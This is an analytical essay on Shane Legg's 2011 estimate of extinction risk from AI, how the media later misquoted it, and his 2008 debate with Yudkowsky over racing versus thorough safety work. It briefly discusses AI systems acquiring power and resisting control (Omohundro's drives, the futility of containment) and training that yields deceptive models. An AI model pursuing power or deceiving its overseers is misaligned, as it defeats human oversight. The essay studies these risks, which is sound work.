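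How much the choice of reading matters depends on how likely AI is to be "badly done". Under the definition in Kruel's later letters, an AGI that can modify itself is badly done unless someone can prove it isn't dangerous. Nobody knows how to prove that about any such system, so nearly every AGI would count as badly done, and the two readings would give almost the same result. If Legg took "badly done" to mean that the developers were reckless, the two readings give very different results, and the danger from AI in general is much smaller than his figures.

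### From a conditional chance to an overall one

On neither reading did Legg give the overall chance that AI will cause human extinction. For that, someone first has to build human-level AI, and on the more likely reading they also have to do it badly. The overall chance by a given date is roughly a product of three numbers:

P(AGI by the date) × P(badly done, given AGI) × P(extinction, given badly done AGI)

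In the same interview, Legg gave the first and last of the three probabilities: a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe, and 5% or 50% for extinction. He never gave the middle probability. If it were 50%, a figure invented for this example, the overall chance of extinction from an AGI built by 2050 would be between 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0225 and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, or about 2% to 22%.

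The result changes a great deal with the invented number:

| Chance that AGI is badly done (invented) | Overall chance, using Legg's 5% | Overall chance, using Legg's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.25% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 4.05% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 4.5% | 45% |

The bottom row also applies if Legg meant human-level AI of any kind. The risks in the table range from under 0.5% to close to 50%, and all are consistent with what he told Kruel.

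The formula is still simplified. It assumes that well-made AI never causes extinction, though people could do terrible things with a machine that works as intended. The 90% also assumes that no war or other disaster interferes, and allowing for one would lower all the results a little. If a race between companies brings AGI sooner, it may also make careless work more likely, so any estimate of the middle number should take into account when AGI arrives.

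The closest Legg later came to estimating the chance that AGI is badly done was in 2023, when he told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve alignment by 2028. The remaining 30% is the chance that they miss that deadline, which isn't the same as the chance that AGI is badly done or an updated estimate of the chance of extinction. If researchers miss the deadline, they may still succeed in 2030, or AGI may arrive late enough for the delay not to matter. If they meet it, a careless developer could still ignore the solution.

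### Whether it is an estimate at all

Legg's higher figure, 50%, is ten times his lower one, 5%. The gap is wider when expressed as odds, since 50% is even odds and 5% is 19 to 1 against. A range this wide is not much help to anyone deciding how to respond to the risk.

"Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" sounds like Legg naming two values that wouldn't surprise him, and he might also have accepted 2% or 70%. People often write the estimate as "5–50%", which makes it look as though he had worked out limits, but he didn't present the figures as the ends of a range.

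Legg's two values, 5% and 50%, average 27.5% if they are equally likely, but he didn't say they were. Some people think an uncertain probability should be reduced to a single figure in this way, since anyone betting on an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, would need one. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, a common way of combining forecasts, gives about 19%. Neither figure is Legg's estimate, and he might have rejected both. Averaging the two values also wouldn't produce a good estimate if nobody has one.

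One of Legg's other answers may explain why his range was so wide. He thought that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible". An AI could hardly kill everyone within a year unless it first became far more capable than people, which probably requires fast self-improvement. Suppose that fast self-improvement would lead to extinction half the time. The chance of extinction would then be 5% if the chance of fast self-improvement were 10%, and 50% if fast self-improvement were certain. Legg never set out this calculation, but it would produce his figures, and it would mean that most of his uncertainty was about speed.

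Legg's answer is vague, but it shows that he didn't think the danger was negligible, as many researchers then did, or that extinction was nearly certain. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough reason to shut down the whole field. For anyone who agrees, it hardly matters where in Legg's range the true probability lies.

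The gap between Legg's two figures, 5% and 50%, matters more to someone who expects AGI to save a great many lives, for instance by curing diseases. That person might accept a 5% risk, especially if going without AGI had dangers of its own, but very few people would accept 50%. Most reasonable disagreement about whether to build AGI therefore falls between the two figures. Legg's answer is good evidence that he took the danger seriously in 2011, but it gives little indication of how large he thought it was.

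### What the other researchers told Kruel

Most of the other respondents found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts, which reproduces some of the answers in shortened form. Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1%, Peter Gacs near 1%, and Tim Finin at .001, presumably one in a thousand. Paul Cohen said it was near zero, and Pat Hayes said it was zero and called the idea ludicrous. Nilsson answered 0.01% for the current century, so Legg's lower figure is 500 times Nilsson's.

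Others described a danger without giving a number. J. Storrs Hall could imagine an AI causing extinction if it were part of a military doomsday device and another country's forces tried to call the bluff. Peter Bentley thought an AI was more likely to kill us by being too stupid than by being clever. Michael Dyer was gloomier than Legg in one way, because he was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them around.

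Pei Wang refused to give a figure because he thought it made little sense to talk about probability here, except by dropping its mathematical meaning. Legg had a similar view of the quality of the available estimates, but he gave figures anyway, so people quote him rather than Wang.

The comparison is not quite fair, for a few reasons:

- AI Impacts calls its selection arbitrary, so nobody should calculate an average from it.
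- Those researchers seem to have answered a later version of the question. An AGI that nobody can prove safe might still be perfectly safe, and a condition that includes such machines should produce lower numbers than one limited to AI that has really gone wrong.
- Nilsson's figure covers only this century, and he gave only even odds of AI that could do most human jobs by 2050. Even so, he thought it 90% likely that such an AI would reach superhuman intelligence within five years, which makes 0.01% look strangely low.

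Readers on LessWrong had another explanation. They pointed out that several respondents, though not Nilsson, seemed not to know the main argument for the danger, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. It could therefore be dangerous without hating anyone or becoming "self-aware". Several of Kruel's respondents did seem to be rejecting a scenario from films. William Uther mentioned "Terminator"-style machines, and Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than an AI.

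This explains some of the gap, but it risks dismissing everyone who disagrees as uninformed. Legg had been thinking about superintelligence for years, so he knew the arguments better than most. He had also chosen to spend his career on the subject, which people who don't believe such machines are possible or dangerous rarely do. In 2009, Carl Shulman had raised the same problem about Legg's dates.

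Since then, opinion has moved towards Legg. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. In February 2026 the median among 59 people at a summit on existential risk was 25% by 2100, though attendees are likely to be more worried than most people. Both medians fall between Legg's two figures, but this doesn't amount to agreement, because these respondents were estimating something broader over a much longer time. Still, Legg's answer, which was far out of line with those of most of Kruel's respondents, would now seem fairly ordinary.

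### How people have quoted the answer

Few people outside a small community used to pay attention to figures like these, which are usually called p(doom), slang for the probability that AI leads to some terrible outcome. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in a single week in September 2026 that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. This happened after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. New readers can't tell which conditions have been left out when someone quotes a number, and nearly all of the conditions on Legg's have been left out at one time or another.

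On 29 January 2014, three days after Google's purchase of DeepMind became public, Bianca Bosker of the Huffington Post wrote that Legg had made an ominous prediction in the interview. She quoted his remark that extinction would probably occur eventually, then reported that of all the technologies that could wipe out humanity, he had singled out AI as the number one risk for the century. Both quotations are accurate, but they come from answers to different questions. Together, they make it look as if Legg thought AI would probably cause human extinction soon.

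Readers who saw only a summary had even less chance of noticing. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) condensed the article for readers in Legg's home country and left out the 5%, the 50% and the million years. Currier (2014) copied the article's opening to an ethics blog under Bosker's headline, *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*. That headline strengthened the connection further by presenting Google's planned ethics board as a possible rescue from the extinction Legg had predicted.

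Another report erred in the opposite direction. *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, a 2014 LessWrong thread, quotes a blog connected to the New York Times, which reported Legg as saying that technology and AI could have "negative consequences for humanity". In Kruel's question, "negative" meant that everyone dies, and without that definition the warning is so mild that hardly anyone would disagree with it.

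Business Insider profiled Legg in January 2017, and NZEdge again published a digest. This time the question appeared in full, including "badly done" and both definitions, but the quotation ended at "within a million years", just before Legg's figures. In 2023, TIME used the interview only for Legg's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

More recent collections of quotations do include the figures. *AI Industry Leaders*, a list compiled by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, dates Legg's answer correctly and keeps "I don't know". However, its summary of the question refers to "human extinction level consequences of AI" without mentioning that the question was about badly done AI, and the quotation stops just before Legg's remark that nobody has a good estimate. A reader would think that he was estimating the danger of AI in general and that he trusted his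 figures more than he did.

The most careful version of Legg's answer is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It includes the original question, the year, "I don't know", his doubt about estimates and most of his remark on suffering. The editors marked where they cut the sentence about eventual extinction, and the cut probably makes the answer clearer.

They also explain why they dislike p(doom) figures. They would rather see several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society, because a person who thinks disaster can't be prevented and one who thinks it could be but won't be may give the same number. Kruel's question was a rough attempt at this, since he asked what would happen if people built AI badly. Quotations of the question most often leave out the words "badly done".

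| Version | "Badly done" | Eventual extinction | "I don't know" | 5% and 50% | Nobody has a good estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NZEdge, 2014 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| NZEdge, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ControlAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If Anyone Builds It | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online encyclopedia's p(doom) table | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Lists of p(doom) figures give the least context. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, doesn't include Legg in its *List of p(doom) values*. It warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon, so their figures are hard to compare. Legg did give a time horizon, but his answer would still fit awkwardly on such a list because it covered a single year, while most of the people listed are thinking of decades.

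The online encyclopedia's table lists Legg's estimate as "c. 5–50%", with no note about conditions. It dates the figure to 23 May 2025, when an editor looked up the interview, almost fourteen years after Legg gave it. A reader who took that as the date of the estimate would think Legg made it as Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist, rather than when his company was seven months old.

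## How he has described the danger without a number

Apart from the 5% and the 50%, Legg has described the danger of AI only in words. He has issued warnings, ranked AI against other risks, signed a joint statement and made a few remarks in interviews. These are harder to compare than percentages, but most still rule out some views of the risk.

### The closing pages of the thesis

Legg called the last section of his doctoral thesis "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" He had just discussed three ways people might build them: scaling down a theory such as AIXI, simulating the brain, and breeding programs by artificial evolution. He claimed only that it wasn't obvious that all three would fail, and that the question therefore mattered, because success would have a huge effect.

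Legg was sure that once somebody had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would soon build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quoted I. J. Good, the British mathematician who described such an intelligence explosion in 1965. Legg wrote that people dominate the earth through intelligence rather than size or strength, so it is hard to imagine what would follow if machines far surpassed them. He thought the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", which he didn't describe.

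Legg argued that the profound impact of such machines, and at least a small chance of their arriving in the foreseeable future, were reason enough to prepare. If people waited until the machines looked very likely, he thought, it would be too late to think the issues through. He argued that ethical thinking usually lags behind technology, and that even racial and gender equality took centuries of debate and are still not accepted in many places.

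The small chance in this argument is the chance that the machines arrive. Legg gave no probability, even in words, for what would happen afterwards. He didn't need one, because precautions can be worth taking against quite unlikely events, as with fire insurance. The passage shows that he thought disaster was possible and worth working to prevent, but not how likely he thought it was.

The thesis ends with Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought this was perhaps too pessimistic about human nature, since in his view power is neither good nor evil but "amplifies intention". If there is ever to be "something approaching absolute power", he went on, a superintelligent machine would come close. With careful preparation, people might avert disaster and even bring about an age of prosperity. (The copy in a Swiss university repository has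 "overt disaster", an unlucky misprint. Another copy has the right word.)

People often wrongly credit the phrase about absolute power to interviews. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject written about two years after Google bought DeepMind, does this and puts the phrase beside Legg's remark about the number one risk. The mistake matters because Legg wrote the words as a doctoral student, more than two years before he founded a company, so they aren't an executive's description of his own product. The FAQ also omits Legg's "if" and says he believes that superintelligent AI will be something approaching absolute power.

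### Why he thought intelligence meant power

Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would "by definition" be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. This follows from how he defined intelligence earlier in the thesis, where he turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward it can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer program could describe, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

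By this measure, a very intelligent machine succeeds almost anywhere, whatever its goal. The formula does not depend on whether that goal is good, which fits Legg's view that the same machine could bring disaster or prosperity.

But the step from a high score to power is harder than "by definition" implies. Simple environments account for most of the score, and a world with billions of people is not simple, so a machine could score very well and still do badly in the real world. It would also need some way of acting on the world before its intelligence gave it any power.

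Legg later addressed both problems, at least in part. He told Patel in 2023 that the weights depend on which kind of computer runs the programs that describe the environments, a choice the theory leaves open. He thought it most natural to choose one that emphasises environments like ours, and a machine that scored high on that version would be good at getting results among people. In the same interview he said that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy".

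### The number one risk

In June 2011, Kruel asked Legg whether risks from AI outweighed other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. Legg replied that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

Kruel had also restated this question, asking which risk of human extinction was most likely to have the greatest negative impact on Legg's personal long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Taken literally, the ranking applies to a world where nobody tries to reduce any of these risks. Someone could rank AI first in that case and still expect ordinary safety work to remove most of the risk.

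Legg's ranking also doesn't give a probability. It would fit estimates of 2% for AI and 1.8% for a pathogen, or 40% and 36%. It sets no lower limit on his estimate for AI, but it does set a loose upper limit. Humanity can die out only once, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. If "close second" means at least four fifths as likely, his estimate for AI can't be above about 56%.

The ranking may still be evidence of which of his two figures was nearer his real opinion. If he had put the overall chance of extinction from AI this century at 45%, which is about as high as his other answers to Kruel allow, a pathogen in close second place would be at around 40%, and humanity would have only about a 15% chance of surviving the century. Somebody who believed that would probably have said so, but Legg said only that extinction would probably occur "eventually". Figures of 4% for AI and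 3.5% for a pathogen would fit his answers easily. This is a weak reason to think that his overall estimate was towards the low end, because he may have ranked the pathogen without much thought, and the condition that nobody acts would push both figures up.

Two other answers in the interview show that he didn't regard the danger as remote. He thought that reducing the risks needed much more money, although extra money alone was unlikely to help much and might even make things worse. In his view, the larger obstacle was cultural, because he expected serious study of the risks to stay on the fringe until people believed that AGI could arrive in their lifetimes. He also thought that awareness of the risks was too low, but worried that when it rose, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

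### The extinction statement

For almost twelve years after that, journalists writing about Legg and the danger of AI had to use old material. Sam Shead profiled him for Business Insider in January 2017, and the words about extinction in NZEdge's digest of that profile came from Kruel's interview, which was by then more than five years old.

In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This is a claim about how much attention the risk deserves, which depends on more than its probability. A person could sign because they thought AI was as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, or less likely but hardly anyone was working on it. The statement gives no time frame and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

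Legg had already gone further on his own in 2011, when he ranked AI above pathogens as a risk rather than alongside them. His signature therefore can't show that he had become more worried, but it does show that he still considered extinction a risk after nine years at Google. We can learn little from it about how he differed from his peers, because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

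### What he told TIME and Patel

The strongest wording attributed to Legg since he joined Google is in TIME's September 2023 profile. TIME reported that he said he didn't know what life would be like "if we survive" the development of superintelligent AI, and that he acknowledged that the risks of ever more powerful systems are enormous.

The phrase "if we survive" and the word "enormous" are the journalist's, and neither appears in quotation marks. If Legg said something close to "if we survive", he was treating human extinction as a real possibility, but the phrase could also be the journalist's shorthand for a longer and milder answer. "Enormous" is ambiguous because an enormous risk could mean that a disaster is likely or that an unlikely disaster would be very bad. The word appears in a sentence about Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, who argued that the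 risks justified halting development. Legg evidently disagreed, since he told the magazine that he thought people could get it right.

In the same profile, Lila Ibrahim said that talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Her account is harder to attribute to a journalist's phrasing, but she described her own worry and not what he had told her, so nobody can turn it into a probability. It does suggest that he spoke at least as seriously in private as in public.

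In their October 2023 interview, Patel and Legg spent about ten minutes on how to align very capable systems. Legg said that he had been worried about AGI safety for a long time, "well before DeepMind". He also referred to "so-called doomers", which sounds dismissive out of context. He used the phrase while explaining that people would have to choose which ethics an AI should follow. He doubted that a best possible set of ethics existed, but was pretty sure that people could come up with one much better than the behaviour the doomers feared.

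Most of the pessimists Legg had in mind would probably agree with this claim about what people can write down, because they mainly fear that the machine won't follow the principles its makers choose. Patel made this objection several times, and Legg replied with his proposal for a system that reasons about ethics step by step while people check the reasoning. The phrase "so-called" distances him somewhat from the pessimists, but he disagrees with them about how hard the problem is and didn't deny that failure would be catastrophic.

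Legg also said in the interview that his expectation for the coming years was "mostly a positive one", a remark that could be over-read. Patel had asked what the time up to 2028 would look like if AGI arrived that year, so Legg was describing the period before AGI, in which he expected more factual models, a great many useful applications and some misuse. Patel did not ask him there about the years after AGI, when an extinction would be most likely, so someone who thought the chance of disaster was 50% could have given the same answer.

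### The conversation of December 2025

Two years later Legg told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that his main focus was now what would happen if AGI turned out to be reasonably safe for its level of capability. He raised questions about whether such a system would be conscious, how society would distribute wealth when people's labour was worth less, and what universities should do about it. Fry asked whether it felt like March 2020, when experts could see the pandemic coming and other people were still going to the pub, and he said it did, a bit.

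This could mean that he had become less worried about safety, but a person can also study what happens if a problem is solved without believing that it will be. Legg still described safety as very much unfinished, and he said that making an AI reason reliably about ethics was an unsolved and very important problem. He also thought that global competition might prevent people from stopping the development of superintelligence, in which case they would have to think very hard about how to make it extremely ethical.

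Fry asked how people could be sure that such a system would reason in the right direction, and Legg replied that they couldn't guarantee it. He compared AI to surgery, saying that a surgeon who calls an operation 100% safe isn't telling the truth. He said developers have to make their systems as safe as they can, weigh the benefits against the risks, watch what happens after release and withdraw a system that fails too often.

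The comparison implies that he sees a risk above zero, but it is misleading about the size of the risk and about what anyone can do afterwards. A good surgeon can usually tell the patient roughly how often the operation goes wrong, because other people have had it before. There is no such record for AGI. The patient also accepts the risk personally, whereas a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. People can withdraw a faulty AI system in 2025, but that may not work for a machine with nearly absolute power.

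Legg also said that if people could harness the technology, this could be "a real golden age". His thesis had already ended with a similarly conditional hope for an age of prosperity.

### No figure since 2011

Legg seems to have given no probability of catastrophe in public since 2011. The TIME profile and his interviews with Patel and Fry contain none, and the numbers in The Decoder's report on the Fry conversation are all about dates. The published summary of his September 2026 interview with the Financial Times has none either. The summary is only a few lines long, but if Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist had estimated the chance of extinction, it would almost certainly have opened with that.

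The collections of quotations are also good evidence that he has not given another widely known estimate. ControlAI and the Wikipedia editors who maintain its p(doom) table look for such figures, and both still use the one he gave Kruel. He may have given another that few people noticed, at a conference or on a little-known podcast.

Some other leaders of AI companies have been more willing to give a number. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has several times put the chance of AI going badly wrong at 10% to 20%. Neither figure is for extinction alone, so neither is directly comparable with Legg's. Hassabis declined to give a number on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025. He said a figure would imply a precision nobody has, but the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible.

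Legg might be silent for the same reason. He told Kruel in 2011 that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, and if he still believes that, he has little reason to offer one. But he gave two figures then anyway. He also told TIME that there was a 70% chance of solving alignment by 2028, even though nobody had a trend or a precedent to base that on. Doubt about the numbers is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it.

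Corporate caution is a better explanation for the years before 2023. In 2014 he gave it as his reason for not answering a LessWrong member who wanted an update. Since 2023 he has been free to discuss the danger and to sign a statement about extinction. A percentage would still be more awkward for Google than a signature, because newspapers would repeat it for years and opponents could quote it in court or in parliament. The one probability he has given about safety since 2011 is the chance that things go well. That may reflect the same caution, or TIME may have asked him only about the chance of success.

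Legg has probably given no number since 2023 mostly because interviewers haven't asked for one. Patel read out Legg's 2011 forecast for AGI and questioned him closely about alignment, but didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was. Neither did Fry, who was working for Legg's own company. Kruel did ask, and Legg answered with numbers. But that is only one case, from a time when Legg had far less to lose, and he might well decline today, as Hassabis did.

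## Whether safety can be worked out before the machine exists

Legg has said more about how to reduce the danger than about how large it is. Since 2008 he has argued that people can't get far in making a powerful AI safe until they know roughly how it will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute thought that anyone who built one without knowing it was safe would probably kill everybody. They argued about this three years before Legg gave his estimates of 5% and 50%.

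### The exchange of 2008

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky writes that he once planned to build an AI at full speed, but realised in late 2002 that the plan, so far as it made sense at all, would have been fatal. He compares an AGI project to walking across ground that might hide a landmine. He thought the only safe rule was to stay put until he knew there was no mine, despite the many clever arguments for taking the next step.

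Legg wrote four comments under the post. He summed up Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AGI, and he called this risky. Together, his comments make the following argument:

1. People who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss some important things.
2. Solving Friendliness will take longer than building the first powerful AGI.
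3. Yudkowsky's group is one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it is unlikely to finish first.
4. Most of the AI researchers Legg talks to think that worrying about AGI safety is nuts, even those who expect superintelligent machines within a few decades.
5. The first powerful AGI is likely to be the one that matters.

He concluded that people should "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because provably safe designs on paper would be of little use if people were already dead.

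Yudkowsky's side of the argument was this:

1. Friendliness is not a module that engineers can add to an AI. It is a property of the whole design, so research on Friendliness is research on AGI with the unstable designs crossed out.
2. Safe designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and the people trying to build AGI don't understand even the basic problems.
3. The test is pass or fail. A team that is more careful than its rivals but still falls short will die with everyone else.
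4. Reaching AGI first without Friendliness is therefore worth nothing.
5. Rivals are less of a threat than they seem, because people clever enough to succeed will probably notice the danger and stop.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, told Legg that there was "no point in getting there faster" without a plan known to end well. Yudkowsky didn't say this himself, but it follows from his view that the test is pass or fail, and he praised one of Nesov's later replies in the thread.

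Yudkowsky's point about modules corrects Legg's summary. Yudkowsky wanted to design one machine that was Friendly from the start, rather than finish a theory of safety and then start on a separate machine. Legg accepted this but said his point still held, because designing a safe AGI is still harder than designing any AGI. Legg was right that the correction doesn't help Yudkowsky in a race. But it does weaken his complaint that Yudkowsky would be working without a design, though Yudkowsky had no design to show in 2008.

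Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether safety comes in degrees. Nesov thought it didn't, and compared it to a secret key 150 bits long. Someone who knows the first 100 bits has about one chance in 1,100 trillion of guessing the rest in one try. Finding ten more bits at the last minute improves the odds to about one in 1.1 trillion, which is a thousand times better but still practically impossible. If AGI safety is like this, a hurried safety effort is a waste of time. If it is more like car safety, where brakes help even without seat belts, Legg's advice is sensible.

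The chance of a good outcome is F × S + (1 − F) × R, where F is the chance that a careful team is first to build AGI, S is the chance that its AGI is safe, and R is the chance that a careless rival's AGI is safe. The figures below are invented, with R set at 1%.

| Strategy | Chance of being first | Chance that its AGI is safe | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and thorough | 2% | 90% | 2.8% |
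| Faster, if partial safety work helps | 20% | 30% | 6.8% |
| Faster, if partial safety work is nearly useless | 20% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Moving faster is better than being thorough in the second row but worse in the third, and the rows differ only in how much a partial effort helps. Legg and Yudkowsky could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions. Carl Shulman, who would question Legg's dates the following year, wrote in the same thread that cutting back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival is not wrong in principle, but that people go wrong when they apply the argument in a biased way. A team that wants to build AGI anyway has a reason to overrate its own caution and its rivals' carelessness.

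Yudkowsky believed that sufficiently intelligent and knowledgeable rivals would stop, and he called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs". That belief now looks wrong. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and continued to build. Legg is an even clearer counterexample, because he had followed Yudkowsky's argument closely enough to dispute it, and he founded DeepMind two years later. A later reader of the thread gave the likely reason, that intelligent people can differ in how much risk they will take with other people's lives, and that institutions put pressure on the people inside them.

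Legg also wrote that if somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he would rather it be one that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would. Taken literally, this puts the chance of extinction above 50% even when the builders had thought about safety, which is at or above the top of what he told Alexander Kruel in 2011. He was probably exaggerating to sharpen the comparison. But he could have made the same point with a fairly safe machine, so the remark is some evidence that he took the danger as seriously as Yudkowsky did.

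Nesov conceded that if a safety team could convince the leading AGI project that the danger was real, and the project let the team work on Friendliness, the project would become a Friendly AI project. This fits Legg's later career in some ways. But Nesov meant a project that would then stop racing, and Google DeepMind is still in the race despite having a safety team.

### The Halloween scenario

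A year after this exchange Legg turned his forecast that safety would take longer than AGI into a scenario with dates. The last slide of his talk at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009, as Wood recorded it, made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers with petaflop power, which is 10^15 calculations a second, will be widely available.
2. AI researchers will have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks".
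3. Scientists will understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some of them would get promising results and gain access to the largest supercomputers, which by then would do 10^18 calculations a second. The problem, he added, was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood found this frightening because an algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop computer would suddenly have a thousand times as much computing power, and a superintelligence might appear with unpredictable results.

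Wood thought the assumption about desktop computers was the least contentious, but on a literal reading it was wrong. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest graphics card for gamers in 2022, does about 80 trillion calculations a second in the single-precision arithmetic used for graphics, so a petaflop would take about twelve of them. In the more precise arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, the card is several hundred times too slow. But neural networks can run on much less precise numbers, and at that precision Nvidia advertised the same card at over a petaflop. Legg was therefore about right for the arithmetic that neural networks use.

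The assumption about deep belief networks is harder to judge, partly because Wood's wording is odd. A deep belief network is itself an algorithm, a stack of simple networks that learns patterns one layer at a time, so researchers had no need to replicate it. Perhaps Legg meant that they would understand why such networks work and build much better ones. If so, he was only partly right. Researchers largely abandoned deep belief networks soon after 2012, when they found that they could train many layers at once with enough data and computing power. By the early 2020s they had far more powerful descendants, but they still couldn't fully explain why these worked, which is bad for safety.

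According to Wood, roughly the first 30 slides of the talk supported this assumption, but the example he gives from them is a different kind of algorithm, MC-AIXI, which approximates Marcus Hutter's ideal agent by sampling possible futures. Without built-in strategies, it had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, simple, partly hidden mazes, and a version of Pac-Man. Its developers were teaching it draughts and planned to move on to chess. The program that later learned chess from its rules alone was DeepMind's AlphaZero, in 2017, which used deep neural networks.

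As in his year-end post, Legg based his assumption about the brain on the forecasts of neuroscientists who expected to understand the reward system within about ten years. New genetically modified mice let them switch parts of it on and off. Their forecast was slightly too optimistic. The leading theory is still that the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and DeepMind researchers refined it in 2020. In 2022, another group argued that dopamine in mice fits a different theory of learning better. The delay hardly affected the scenario, since the AI systems of the 2020s owe little to detailed findings about dopamine.

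The conclusions turned out mostly right despite this. Many groups are trying to build AGI, though their neural networks resemble the brain only loosely. They also got exaflop machines, but by buying or renting them, whereas Legg had expected results to come first and access to public supercomputers to follow. The most important difference from the nightmare is that companies built larger and larger clusters and tried out a model at each size, instead of taking a design that was almost human on a desktop and running it a thousand times larger overnight.

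Legg's main worry came true, as nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI in the early 2020s. That alone was easy to predict, since very few people were working on one. The forecast mattered because Legg also predicted progress in AI capability fairly accurately, and expected powerful AI to arrive before a theory of how to make it safe.

Wood considered two responses and liked neither. He thought shifting research from AGI to Friendly AI would be very hard because researchers work independently in many parts of the world. Looking for reasons to expect AGI later seemed reckless to him. Dirk Bruere, a reader, commented that people probably can't create Friendly AI until they understand AGI, which might be too late unless they could somehow constrain the AGI to work on Friendly AI itself. Several AI companies now hope to do something similar by having AI systems help with alignment research.

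### The chicken and the egg

In June 2011 Kruel asked Legg whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting to solve AGI. Legg replied that there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and certainly didn't agree on how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make one safe. He agreed that people could usefully deal with some theoretical issues, but he thought an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

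Legg had made the same argument to Yudkowsky about missing important things, but this time he left out the argument about rivals. He may have done so because he now had rivals himself, or because Kruel had asked about order and not about competition. His case is weaker without it, because if nobody else were close to AGI, people could respond to a shaky analysis by spending another thirty years on it.

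His answer also covers only half of a chicken-and-egg problem, which is that people need to understand AGI to make it safe. The other half is Yudkowsky's view that they need to make it safe before they build it. If both are strictly true and understanding requires building, nobody can ever start. The usual way out is to build a weak system, learn to control it, and then build a slightly stronger one. Legg didn't describe this approach to Kruel, but he and his colleagues later followed it. It works only if the weak systems resemble the strong ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

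In his thesis three years earlier, Legg had warned against leaving the subject until superintelligent machines looked very likely. This is compatible with his later statement, since people can debate the ethics, raise money and study the theory long before they can prove that a design is safe. But by the time researchers understand AGI well enough for a solid analysis, they may be very close to building it.

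A reader of the interview on LessWrong objected that working towards a concrete understanding of AGI isn't the same as trying to build one. Researchers could understand a space of designs, verify that it is safe, and then explore within it. Computer scientists do this routinely on a smaller scale. Some programming languages have rules that prevent certain kinds of memory error, and their designers can prove this for every possible program without running any of them.

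The objection shows that Legg's answer doesn't follow by logic alone, but the method is much harder to apply to AGI than to programming languages, partly because "safe for humanity" lacks the exact definition that a memory error has. The design space also has to contain a design that works, and in 2011 nobody knew where to look for one. The biggest difficulty, which became clear later, is that designers choose a modern AI system's network structure and the way it learns, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. The same design can produce a helpful system or a deceptive one, so verifying the design space would mean proving something about every network that training could produce.

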